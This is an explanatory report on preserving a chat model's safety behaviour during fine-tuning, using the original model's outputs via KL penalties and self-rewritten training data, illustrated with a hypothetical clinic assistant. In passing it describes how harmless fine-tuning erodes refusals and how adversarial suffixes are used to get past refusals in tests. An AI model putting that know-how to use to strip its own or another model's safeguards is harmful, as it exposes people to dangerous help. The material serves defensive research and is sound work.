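# Using an aligned model's own outputs as the safety reference during fine-tuning

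## Why would a fine-tuner use the original model's outputs as a safety standard?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. The *fine-tuner*, whoever does this further training, commonly starts with a chat model that a company, the *developer*, has trained to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests, and then released. Fine-tuning can weaken that safety behaviour, even when nothing in the new examples is harmful. One way to guard against this is to use the model as released, the *original model*, as the standard, and train the new model to keep its responses close to the original's.

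A clinic that wants a front-desk assistant might download an open-weight chat model, one whose parameters (weights) the developer has published for others to run and modify. It then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 dialogues in which staff book appointments and triage patients, or sort them by urgency. The clinic wants the model to improve at these two tasks and otherwise behave as it did before. The model should still decline to help someone poison a relative, still answer an ordinary question about ibuprofen, and still write decent Spanish. The clinic has no complete list of the behaviors it wants to preserve, and nobody could write one.

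### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it to predict the next token in very large collections of text. The resulting model can continue a passage on almost any subject, including harmful ones, but it does not consistently act as an assistant. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes alignment as closing this gap between predicting text and behaving as people intend, and names two common techniques for it.

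In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. Some of the prompts are harmful requests, and the good responses to those are refusals. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer may use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the chat model until its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation, a more recent variant, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the comparisons.

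Much of the developer's judgement goes into deciding which requests the model should refuse. A model that declines harmless requests is over-refusing, which is a serious problem for a clinic because a nurse who asks about the toxic dose of paracetamol usually needs the answer.

### What harmless training data does to refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a loss of this form:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid u_i)$$

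Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which start at the original model's values. Each $u_i$ is a prompt, and $a_i$ is the response the fine-tuner wants. For the clinic, $m$ is 5,000. Each training step changes the weights to make the clinic's replies more probable. The sum has no terms for prompts outside the clinic's data. If a change improves triage replies but also makes the model more likely to explain how to forge a prescription, the loss is just as low as it would have been without the side effect.

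Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs less hardware. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The fine-tuner scales their product by $s$ and adds it to $W$, giving $W + sBA$. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026), the trainable part was between 0.24% and 0.41% of the model's parameters. A clinic with one graphics card would probably use LoRA.

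Qi and colleagues showed early on that fine-tuning on benign data can make a model less safe. They wrote 330 harmful instructions based on the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies, had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted the share that got a 5. After a single pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, that share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

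The effect persists in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with five passes over Alpaca subsets, one the same size as the clinic's dataset. The figures are the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
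| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 57.9% |

The full fine-tuning rows look worst, but partly because the training damaged the model's general abilities. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, the Llama model fell from 68.6% to 28.0% after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. A clinic would notice that much damage and discard the model. The LoRA run on the same data is more worrying because unsafe responses rose sevenfold while MMLU fell only to 65.3%, so someone who tested only the model's capabilities would have deployed it.

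Two obvious precautions did not help much. Guo and colleagues gave one Llama model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts, which reduced its rate of unsafe responses to zero, but full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. They also tried picking the 100 examples whose training signal was least like that of harmful data. For the standard Llama model, this lowered the rate from 76.2% to 52.7%, which is still far too high, so the clinic cannot solve the problem by vetting its dialogues.

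The damage is sometimes smaller. Paramkusham fine-tuned three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters with LoRA on healthcare, legal and finance data, and tested them on 200 harmful requests. Among the safety-aligned models, compliance rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average, though it rose by 10.3 for Google's Gemma-2 2B on healthcare data. The larger loss was in truthfulness. After healthcare and finance training, the same Gemma model scored between 5.6 and 6.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. These results do not contradict those of Guo and colleagues, because Paramkusham used smaller models and narrower training data, and scored responses by refusal phrases instead of with a judge model. But the clinic cannot predict its own result from the literature.

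Published medical models vary just as widely. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a range of systems on 1,100 high-risk medical queries, on topics such as overdose and covert poisoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of them. For the medical models with 8 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 4.8% to 62.7%. These models come from different makers with different recipes, so the spread doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, but it does show that a medical fine-tune can be nearly as safe as a good general model or far less safe.

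### What the fine-tuner knows about the intended behaviour

If the clinic wants to preserve the developer's intentions, it might start by reading the developer's published guidelines. OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024, which sets out how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them and stay within safety limits. Some of its rules are fixed, and others are defaults that a user or business may override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 18, 2026 revision that, among other changes, clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Anthropic released the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank responses.

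These documents are long and unusually frank, but they leave out most of what the clinic would need. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it is not trying to cover its whole training process or "every internal policy distinction". *Claude's Constitution* leaves room for more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, where a clinic's hard cases lie. It also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. A clinic that has downloaded another developer's model learns nothing certain about that model from either text, and many open-weight models come with little more than a short technical description and a licence.

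The safety data, the reward models and the developer's staff decisions on difficult cases would settle the matter, but developers mostly keep these to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of large AI developers, lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, although developers of open models score above average overall. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) experimented on four models with downloadable weights, only one of which, OLMo2, came with its training data.

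When the original safety data is available, mixing it into the fine-tuning data is an easy remedy. Fang and colleagues made the original safety examples a tenth of the training mix for OLMo2, and the average share of harmful responses across five tasks was 0.60%, against 0.95% without them. For the other models, they substituted public safety datasets, and the results were erratic. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a dataset called Aegis cut the average from 6.28% to 3.62%, while another, BeaverTails, raised it to 31.60%. When Paramkusham mixed in preferred responses from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with human preference labels, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 9.6 points in the aligned models, though the legal and finance runs also used several times more domain data than the runs without safety examples. A public dataset reflects other people's decisions about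 which requests to refuse, and there is no reason to expect those decisions to match the behavior of the model that the clinic downloaded.

The clinic could also write its own safety examples. It might need only a few to restore plain refusals: after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 50. They argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal signal for refusing in place but lets a signal for complying overtake it, which would explain why so little data brings refusals back. It is harder to know which examples to write. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, note that preference data for a particular domain is often unavailable. In their tests, a public medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-chat refused all 100 requests from a standard harmful set but failed to refuse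 28.8% of harmful medical requests. Fifty generic refusals might therefore leave the clinic with a model that passes the standard test but still complies with harmful medical requests. They also wouldn't help preserve the model's truthfulness, tone or Spanish.

### The original model as an implicit specification

The clinic does have the original model. It can run any prompt through the model as often as it likes, paying only for computing time. It gets back a response and, because it holds the weights, the probability that the model assigned to every possible next token. Those outputs reflect the developer's safety data, reward models and rulings on hard cases, none of which the clinic has seen. They also cover behaviour that no safety dataset lists, such as how the model hedges a medical answer or when it suggests calling an ambulance. The outputs can therefore serve as an implicit specification,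 from which the clinic infers the intended behaviour without a written statement of it.

A fine-tuned model can depart from what its developer intended for two reasons. First, the original model can already differ from the intention. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully match its Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation. Second, fine-tuning moves the new model away from the original, as in the experiments above. Using the original's outputs as a reference addresses only the second problem, by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original. If the original wrongly refuses the nurse's question about paracetamol, a fine-tuned model that matches it exactly will refuse it too.

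The constraint also applies directly only to the prompts used to compare the two models, called the *reference prompts*. Suppose the clinic picks 2,000 general questions in English. Training then keeps the new model close to the original on those questions. The original's behaviour may or may not carry over to a message in Spanish asking for help with a faked sick note, depending on how the training generalises, and only testing can show whether it does.

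Fine-tuners have three main ways to apply the idea. A KL penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. In rewriting, the original model restates the clinic's 5,000 replies in its own words before training begins, so the new model trains on phrasing that the original was already likely to produce. Replay mixes the clinic's dialogues with the original model's responses to other prompts, including harmful requests.

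The choice of method depends partly on the fine-tuner's access to the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes over the data. A customer with this access cannot add a penalty to the loss, but can still rewrite the dataset or add replayed responses to it. The clinic has the weights on its own machine, so it can use any of the three methods.

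## How does a KL penalty toward the original model work, and what does it guarantee?

During training, the clinic runs the original and new models on the same text and penalizes the new one for differences between their next-token probabilities. Developers already use this penalty in preference training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the usual objective there as the reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty guarantees an upper limit on how often the new model can do what the original rarely did, but that limit is high and holds only for the prompts on which the clinic measures the divergence.

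### Two directions of KL divergence

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For each token, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$, then averages these logarithms using $P$ as the weights. The average is in nats if the logarithms are natural. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that the result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, which matters in fine-tuning.

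Suppose someone asks the clinic's assistant how to forge a prescription, and its response can start with only three tokens. "I" begins "I can't help with that", "Sorry" begins an apology and a refusal, and "Sure" begins the instructions. Model A is a fine-tuned model that has started to comply, while Model B still refuses but has settled on one way of doing so.

| First token | Original | Model A | Model B |
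|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.989 |
| "Sorry" | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.010 |
| KL(new‖original) | | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| KL(original‖new) | | 0.31 | 1.40 |

For Model A, KL(new‖original) is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.70) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.29) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.01), or −0.17 − 0.07 + 1.02 = 0.78 nats. "Sure" has become thirty times as likely, and its term is larger than the total because the other two are negative. KL(original‖new) weights each term by the original model's probability, so "Sure" has a weight of only 0.01 and contributes −0.03. The new compliance raises this KL only by taking probability away from "I" and "Sorry".

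KL(new‖original), usually called reverse KL, is therefore large when the new model does things the original hardly ever did. KL(original‖new), or forward KL, is large when the new model stops doing things the original did. A clinic that fears new bad behaviour has reason to prefer reverse KL, while one that fears its model will lose its Spanish or stop suggesting an ambulance has reason to prefer forward KL. But neither direction separates good changes from bad ones. Model B begins to comply exactly as often as the original, yet its forward KL is more than four times Model A's.

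### One training step

The full loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the clinic uses LoRA and draws four of its 5,000 dialogues. It first runs the new model on them. At each position in a reply, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 tokens in recent models. The task loss uses only the probability of the token that comes next in the clinic's text.

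The clinic then runs the original model over the same four dialogues. It does this by switching off the LoRA adapter, which changes the weights from $W + sBA$ back to the original $W$, so it doesn't need a second model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) get the original model's probabilities this way in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* and note that it takes very little extra memory.

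Each position now has two complete distributions. The training code computes the KL sum over the vocabulary at each position, averages over positions, multiplies by $\lambda$ and adds the result to the task loss. It then works out how this total loss would change with each entry of $A$ and $B$, and adjusts those entries to lower the loss.

The effect on a single token is easiest to follow in its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Write $p(k)$ for the new model's probability of token $k$ and $p_0(k)$ for the original's. The gradient of KL(original‖new) with respect to the logit of $k$ is simply $p(k) - p_0(k)$. For KL(new‖original), *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives

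$$p(k)\left[\ln\frac{p(k)}{p_0(k)} - \mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original})\right]$$

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient. For "Sure" in Model A, the gradient is 0.79 under KL(new‖original) and 0.29 under KL(original‖new), so both penalties lower the logit of this compliant opening, the first more strongly. For "Sorry" in Model B, the gradients are −0.006 and −0.29, respectively. KL(original‖new) would restore the lost apology, but KL(new‖original) would have little effect because its gradient is scaled by the token's own tiny probability. KL(new‖original) is therefore better at suppressing new behaviors than at restoring lost ones.

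*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the size of that effect by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to match a teacher model's probabilities, then swapping the direction. On news facts that were new to the model, accuracy was 38% with KL(teacher‖student) and 11% with KL(student‖teacher). However, the model in that experiment learned by reducing the divergence, whereas a KL penalty restrains learning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) used KL as a restraint while training a small model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and KL(new‖original) worked better. Neither comparison measured safety, so the clinic can't use them to choose a direction.

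The penalty has no effect at the first training step. LoRA normally starts with $BA$ equal to zero, so the new model is the same as the original, and both the divergence and its gradient are zero. The penalty starts to act only once the model has drifted. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that for a small change $u$ in the weights, the penalty grows roughly as $\tfrac{1}{2}u^\top F u$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each change of weights, averaged over the prompts on which the clinic computes the penalty. A change that doesn't affect the outputs on those prompts adds nothing to the penalty, however much it alters the outputs on other prompts.

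There is no standard value of $\lambda$. Kaczér and colleagues tried five, from 0.01 to 1.0, and settled on 0.1. With KL(original‖new) computed on the task data, the meaning of the number is fairly concrete. If the model were flexible enough to produce any distribution at a given position, the loss would be lowest at

$$p = \frac{q + \lambda p_0}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $q$ is the distribution of next tokens in the clinic's data. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the best new model is a blend of 91% clinic and 9% original, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is half and half. Some fine-tuners vary the coefficient during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* mentions adjusting it to hold the divergence near a chosen target, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) ties it to a critic model's estimate of how risky the current example is.

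### Which prompts to compute it on

The blend arises because the penalty and the task loss apply to the same text and push the model toward different outputs. Applying both to the same examples is the oldest arrangement, and it goes back to image recognition. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) had much the same problem as the clinic, since they wanted to teach an existing image classifier a new task without the data it had originally learned from. Before training, they ran every new image through the original network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old labels. They then trained on the new labels while keeping the old-label probabilities close to the recorded ones. Their loss raised both sets of probabilities to the power 1/2 and rescaled them, so that small probabilities counted for more, but other measures of similarity worked about as well.

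The similarity between the new images and the old ones mattered more. Li and Hoiem started with a network that recognised about 57% of images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object categories. After it learned a second set of everyday objects, its ImageNet accuracy was 56.2% with their method and 55.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, so the method prevented about half of a small loss. After it learned handwritten digits instead, the figures were 49.8% and 47.0%, while training on the old images alongside the digits kept accuracy at 57.0%. Matching the original network's outputs on the digits prevented less than a third of the loss, because pictures of digits give very little information about how a network tells one breed of dog from another.

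For a language model, the equivalent is to compute the penalty on the fine-tuning data, as Kaczér and colleagues do. This requires no extra prompts, and there is some evidence that it also helps preserve performance on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned many models with different methods and settings, measured KL(original‖new) on the new task, and compared it with how much each model had lost on unrelated tests. In a small image-classification experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the divergence explained 71%.

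For the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct labels would change the model least, and a model trained on those labels forgot less than any other. This makes it more likely that the divergence causes forgetting and isn't just a symptom of it. But they don't explain the mechanism, and their language benchmarks, which covered areas such as general knowledge, truthfulness and coding, didn't test refusals. The pattern might also weaken once training directly reduces the divergence, since a model could then stay close to the original on the task and drift elsewhere.

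Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied a question closer to the clinic's. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 grade-school maths examples, replacing some of them with harmful requests and compliant answers. One method trained the model to match the safety-trained model's outputs on the fine-tuning data, and another did so on 250 stored harmful prompts. The figures are the share of harmful test requests that drew an unsafe response.

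| Harmful share of the data | No matching | Matching on task data | Matching on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

With clean data, the choice of prompts made little difference. When a fifth of the data was harmful, matching on the task data failed to keep the model safe, while matching on safety prompts succeeded. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt choice, because the task-data method matched the model's last internal layer and the other matched logits. Both methods also used squared differences instead of KL. The results with 10% harmful data are somewhat suspect too, because Alssum and colleagues' main results for task-data matching give identical unsafe rates with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. Still, the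 gap at 20% is too large to dismiss.

Matching the original model on safety prompts can make the new model refuse too many harmless requests. In the runs with 10% harmful data, the model matched on safety prompts refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared with 3.0% for the model matched on task data. The stored safety prompts were all harmful and all paired with refusals, so they included no examples of requests the model should answer. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise computes KL(original‖new) on 100 safety examples, as part of a method aimed mainly at refusals.

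The remaining option is to compute the penalty on general text unrelated to the task. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and computed KL(original‖new) on a separate stream of ordinary text. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well on text generated by the original model and text from another developer's training data, because the probabilities to match came from the original model in both cases. When the original model also writes the text, the penalty has the same average gradient as replay. Using unrelated text also avoids most of the conflict between the data and the original model that is behind the blend formula, since a model with enough spare capacity can follow the clinic's data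 on triage and the original on everything else.

Which parts of the original model's behaviour the clinic keeps therefore depends on the reference prompts. The clinic's appointment dialogues contain few requests for forged prescriptions, so it seems sensible to use a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and general questions in each language its patients speak. The clinic has to come up with these prompts before the original model can answer them.

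### How much bad behaviour a small divergence allows

Suppose the penalty keeps the new model only 0.1 nats per response from the original, and the original responds badly to 0.1% of harmful requests. How often could the new model respond badly to them?

To find out, sort all possible responses into two bins, bad and acceptable. Sorting can only lower a KL divergence or leave it unchanged, a general fact known as the data-processing inequality, which *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) states in a form that fits this case. If the original's bad rate is $a$ and the new model's is $b$, then

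$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original}) \;\ge\; b \ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.037$, the right-hand side is 0.037 × ln 37 + 0.963 × ln(0.963/0.999), or 0.134 − 0.035 = 0.098. At $b = 0.038$ it is 0.102, which is over the limit. So the bad rate can rise to at most about 3.7%.

For the other direction, $a$ and $b$ change places:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new}) \;\ge\; a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

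At $b = 0.10$ this gives −0.005 + 0.104, just under 0.1, so the bad rate can rise to about 10%, a hundred times the original model's rate.

| Divergence per response | Highest bad rate if it limits KL(new‖original) | Highest bad rate if it limits KL(original‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 10% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 64% |

A new model can reach these ceilings exactly by making every bad response more likely by one common factor and every acceptable response less likely by another. The two directions of KL differ most for behaviour that the original never showed. Under KL(original‖new), a limit of 0.1 nats still allows such behaviour in up to 9.5% of responses ($1 - e^{-0.1}$). Under KL(new‖original), the maximum rate falls to zero as the original's probability of the behaviour goes to zero, though it falls slowly.

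Pinsker's inequality is cruder but easier to remember. It limits the change in any rate to $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the divergence in either direction. At 0.1 nats the limit is 22 percentage points, which is too loose to help the clinic much with an event that started at 0.1%.

All this is a worst case. Most of the clinic's divergence would probably come from changes in wording, as the assistant picks up the staff's way of confirming an appointment, and the bad rate might not change. But the size of the divergence doesn't show whether training changed the assistant's greetings or its answers about poisons. Training that searches for high reward is more worrying, because it may find bad behavior that the penalty still allows. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves a result of this kind for situations that are new to both models.

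Training code usually reports divergence per token, which makes the total over a response easy to underestimate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* notes that the divergence over a whole sequence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore comes to 2 nats over a 200-token response. Under KL(new‖original), that is enough to raise the rate of bad responses from 0.1% to 39%.

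Even the sum may not equal KL(new‖original), which is defined over responses that the new model writes, whereas a penalty on the clinic's dialogues compares the models partway through replies that the staff wrote. To measure KL(new‖original), the clinic would sample responses from the new model, divide each one's probability under the new model by its probability under the original, take the logarithm, and average the results.

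### What an average can hide

Training controls only the average divergence across prompts, whereas the calculation so far assumes the same divergence on every prompt. An average of 0.1 nats could come from zero divergence on 99% of prompts and 10 nats on the remaining 1%. In a set of 2,000 reference prompts, the model would then have changed a great deal on 20.

A divergence of 10 nats on a prompt allows almost any change in the model's response. If the original gave a response with probability $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, and the new model gives it every time, KL(new‖original) is $1 \times \ln(1/e^{-10})$, which is exactly 10. In the other direction, a KL(original‖new) of 10 would let the probability of a refusal that the original always gave fall to about 1 in 22,000. If those 20 prompts are the ones about covert poisoning, the clinic's model is dangerous even though its average divergence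 looks excellent. The clinic should therefore check the divergence separately for each kind of prompt, and look at the largest values as well as the mean.

The calculation does not bound the rate of unsafe responses for prompts outside the reference set. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes this limit in its own training runs. The divergences it recorded were small, but every prompt included a safety instruction, so they don't bound the rate of unsafe responses in plain chat, where the instruction is missing. The same would be true for the clinic if it trained with a system prompt about front-desk duties and somebody later ran the model without it.

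### Access and cost

To use a KL penalty, the fine-tuner must be able to change the training loss and must have the original model's probability for every token in the vocabulary. In practice, this means having the model's weights. The probabilities can be saved in advance, but running the original model at each training step is easier because saving them takes so much storage. Li and Hoiem had to store at most 1,000 numbers per image, but 5,000 dialogues with 300-token replies and a 128,000-token vocabulary would take nearly 400 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

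With LoRA, the penalty requires one extra forward pass per step and almost no extra memory. Full fine-tuning also requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory, which takes about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds about a third to each full fine-tuning step. The proportion is somewhat higher with LoRA because its backward pass takes less computation. Kaczér and colleagues call the overhead negligible. Applying the penalty to separate prompts takes more compute, since the new model has to process them too. Marek and colleagues limited this by making the penalty's batches a quarter of the size of the task's.

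Finding a good $\lambda$ may be the larger expense, because each value the clinic tries requires another training run and another round of safety tests. If a customer of a hosted service can't add the penalty, the company running the service can. Kaczér and colleagues designed their experiments with such companies in mind.

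## How does rewriting the training data in the model's own words work?

The original model first restates the staff's replies in the clinic's dialogues. The clinic then fine-tunes on the new versions with the ordinary training loss, without adding a KL penalty. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) called this Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. A 2026 method has the same name but works differently, so this report calls the older one rewriting.

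### From a staff reply to a training example

The rewriting prompt contains the question from the dataset, the existing answer labeled "reference answer", and a request to write a new response using that answer as a guide.

Suppose a mother tells the clinic that her four-year-old son has had a temperature of 38.5 since last night but is drinking normally. In the dataset, the receptionist replies, "Prob viral. Paracetamol + fluids. 3.40 today w/ Dr Shah if you want. 999 if rash or floppy." Given the message and this reply, the original model might keep the advice and the appointment but put them in its own words: "I'm sorry your son is unwell. This is probably a virus, so give him paracetamol and plenty of fluids. Dr Shah can see him at 3.40 today if you'd like. Please call 999 immediately if he develops a rash or becomes floppy."

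Each rewrite then has to pass a check before it goes into the training set. For maths problems, Yang and colleagues extract the final answer from the rewrite and compare it with the one in the dataset. If they match, the rewrite replaces the original answer; otherwise the original stays. They spell out this check only for maths, so the clinic would have to design its own. The clinic could compare the doctor's name, the time and the emergency number, and keep the receptionist's reply if the model had written 4.30 instead of 3.40.

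Such a check misses errors in the rest of the reply, and the published examples contain some. In one, the reference answer wrongly lists Tennessee as a city, and the rewrite repeats the mistake. In another, about slicing Python lists, the rewrite claims that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, when it returns only the second-to-last. At the clinic, a rewrite could have the right appointment but the wrong dose of ibuprofen, so someone with medical training should read a good sample of the rewrites before the clinic uses them.

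### Why a rewritten reply changes the model less

When the model trains on a token it gives probability $p$, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. If the model gives the receptionist's "w/" a probability of 0.001, the gradient is −0.999. If the model's own version uses "with" at the same point, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the gradient is −0.2. The receptionist's shorthand therefore produces large gradients at many positions that have nothing to do with triage, and rewriting removes most of that effect.

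Averaged over all the rewrites the model might produce, the gradient for token $k$ is $p(k) - q(k)$, where $q$ is the original model's distribution when the staff's reply is in its prompt. This has the same form as the gradient of KL(original‖new), with $q$ in place of $p_0$. Training thus moves the new model toward what the original would have written with the staff's reply in its prompt. At positions where the reply doesn't change the original's distribution, $q$ equals $p_0$, and training on the rewritten text keeps the new model close to the original, just as a penalty computed on the clinic's own dialogues would.

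Yang and colleagues tested this account by mixing rewritten and original answers in different proportions. As the share of rewrites rose, the weights changed less, the fine-tuned model's responses stayed more similar to the original model's, and its scores on maths, safety and general helpfulness improved. The link between similarity and safety is partly circular, though, because they measured similarity on harmful requests, and a model that still refuses those requests will give responses similar to the original model's refusals.

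Rewriting works even with a hosted model, and its extra cost is one generated reply for each of the 5,000 examples.

### How much safety rewriting recovered

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA on seven public datasets, with and without rewriting. They then tested the model on the harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, and added a suffix to each instruction to try to get past the model's refusals. Before fine-tuning, 88.85% of its responses counted as safe.

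| Training data | Safe after ordinary training | Safe after rewriting | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 54.81% | 65.58% | 32% |
| LIMA (varied questions) | 58.08% | 78.08% | 65% |
| Dolly (varied instructions) | 26.54% | 72.69% | 74% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 52.69% | 86.15% | 93% |
| OpenHermes (mostly GPT-4 text) | 61.54% | 87.50% | 95% |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 83.65% | 88.65% | 96% |
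| OpenFunctions (calls to software tools) | 87.31% | 94.42% | more than all |

The last column is the number of points rewriting regained divided by the number ordinary training lost. For Dolly, that is (72.69 − 26.54)/(88.85 − 26.54), or 46.15/62.31. For OpenFunctions, ordinary training lost only 1.54 points, and with rewriting the model finished 5.57 points above where it started.

The GSM8K result is by far the weakest. Even with rewriting, about a third of the jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with a ninth before fine-tuning, possibly because a short piece of arithmetic leaves little to rewrite. In the GSM8K example that Yang and colleagues print, the rewrite is nearly the same as the reference answer. The clinic's chatty dialogues leave more room for rewording, which is mildly encouraging, but so do Dolly's answers, and Dolly still lost 16 points.

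Without the suffixes, the losses were smaller. The original model's safe rate was 99.81%, which fell to 82.12% after ordinary training on GSM8K and to 87.12% after training on the rewritten data. Full fine-tuning on GSM8K reduced safety more under jailbreak prompts, to a safe rate of 37.31%. Rewriting raised that rate to 63.46%, recovering about half of the loss.

The extra safety didn't reduce performance on the new task. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.4% to 31.9% with ordinary training and to 34.4% with rewriting. Rewriting also preserved helpfulness. GPT-4 preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time. This rate fell to 23% after ordinary GSM8K training but was 67% with rewriting.

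The safety test is crude, however, because it only checks for refusal phrases. It counts "I can't recommend this, but here is how" as safe, and a harmless but confused reply as unsafe. A model that refused every request would score 100%. The test also uses suffixes chosen in advance. Attackers find these suffixes by searching for ones that work on particular models, and a modest change in the weights can stop a suffix from working without making the model safer. That may be why the OpenFunctions model appears safer than the original. An attacker could still search for a new suffix that works on the clinic's assistant, or rephrase the request. Yang and colleagues leave other kinds of jailbreak to future work.

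### Why another model's text does damage

The clinic might ask a larger, better model to write cleaner replies than its receptionists typed, but fine-tuning on those replies can make the clinic's model much worse at other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct answers to general-knowledge questions, written by the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The smaller model improved on those questions by 11.1 points, but its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fall was 14.6 points. Two of the other tasks were safety tests, but the averages don't show how much of the fall came from them.

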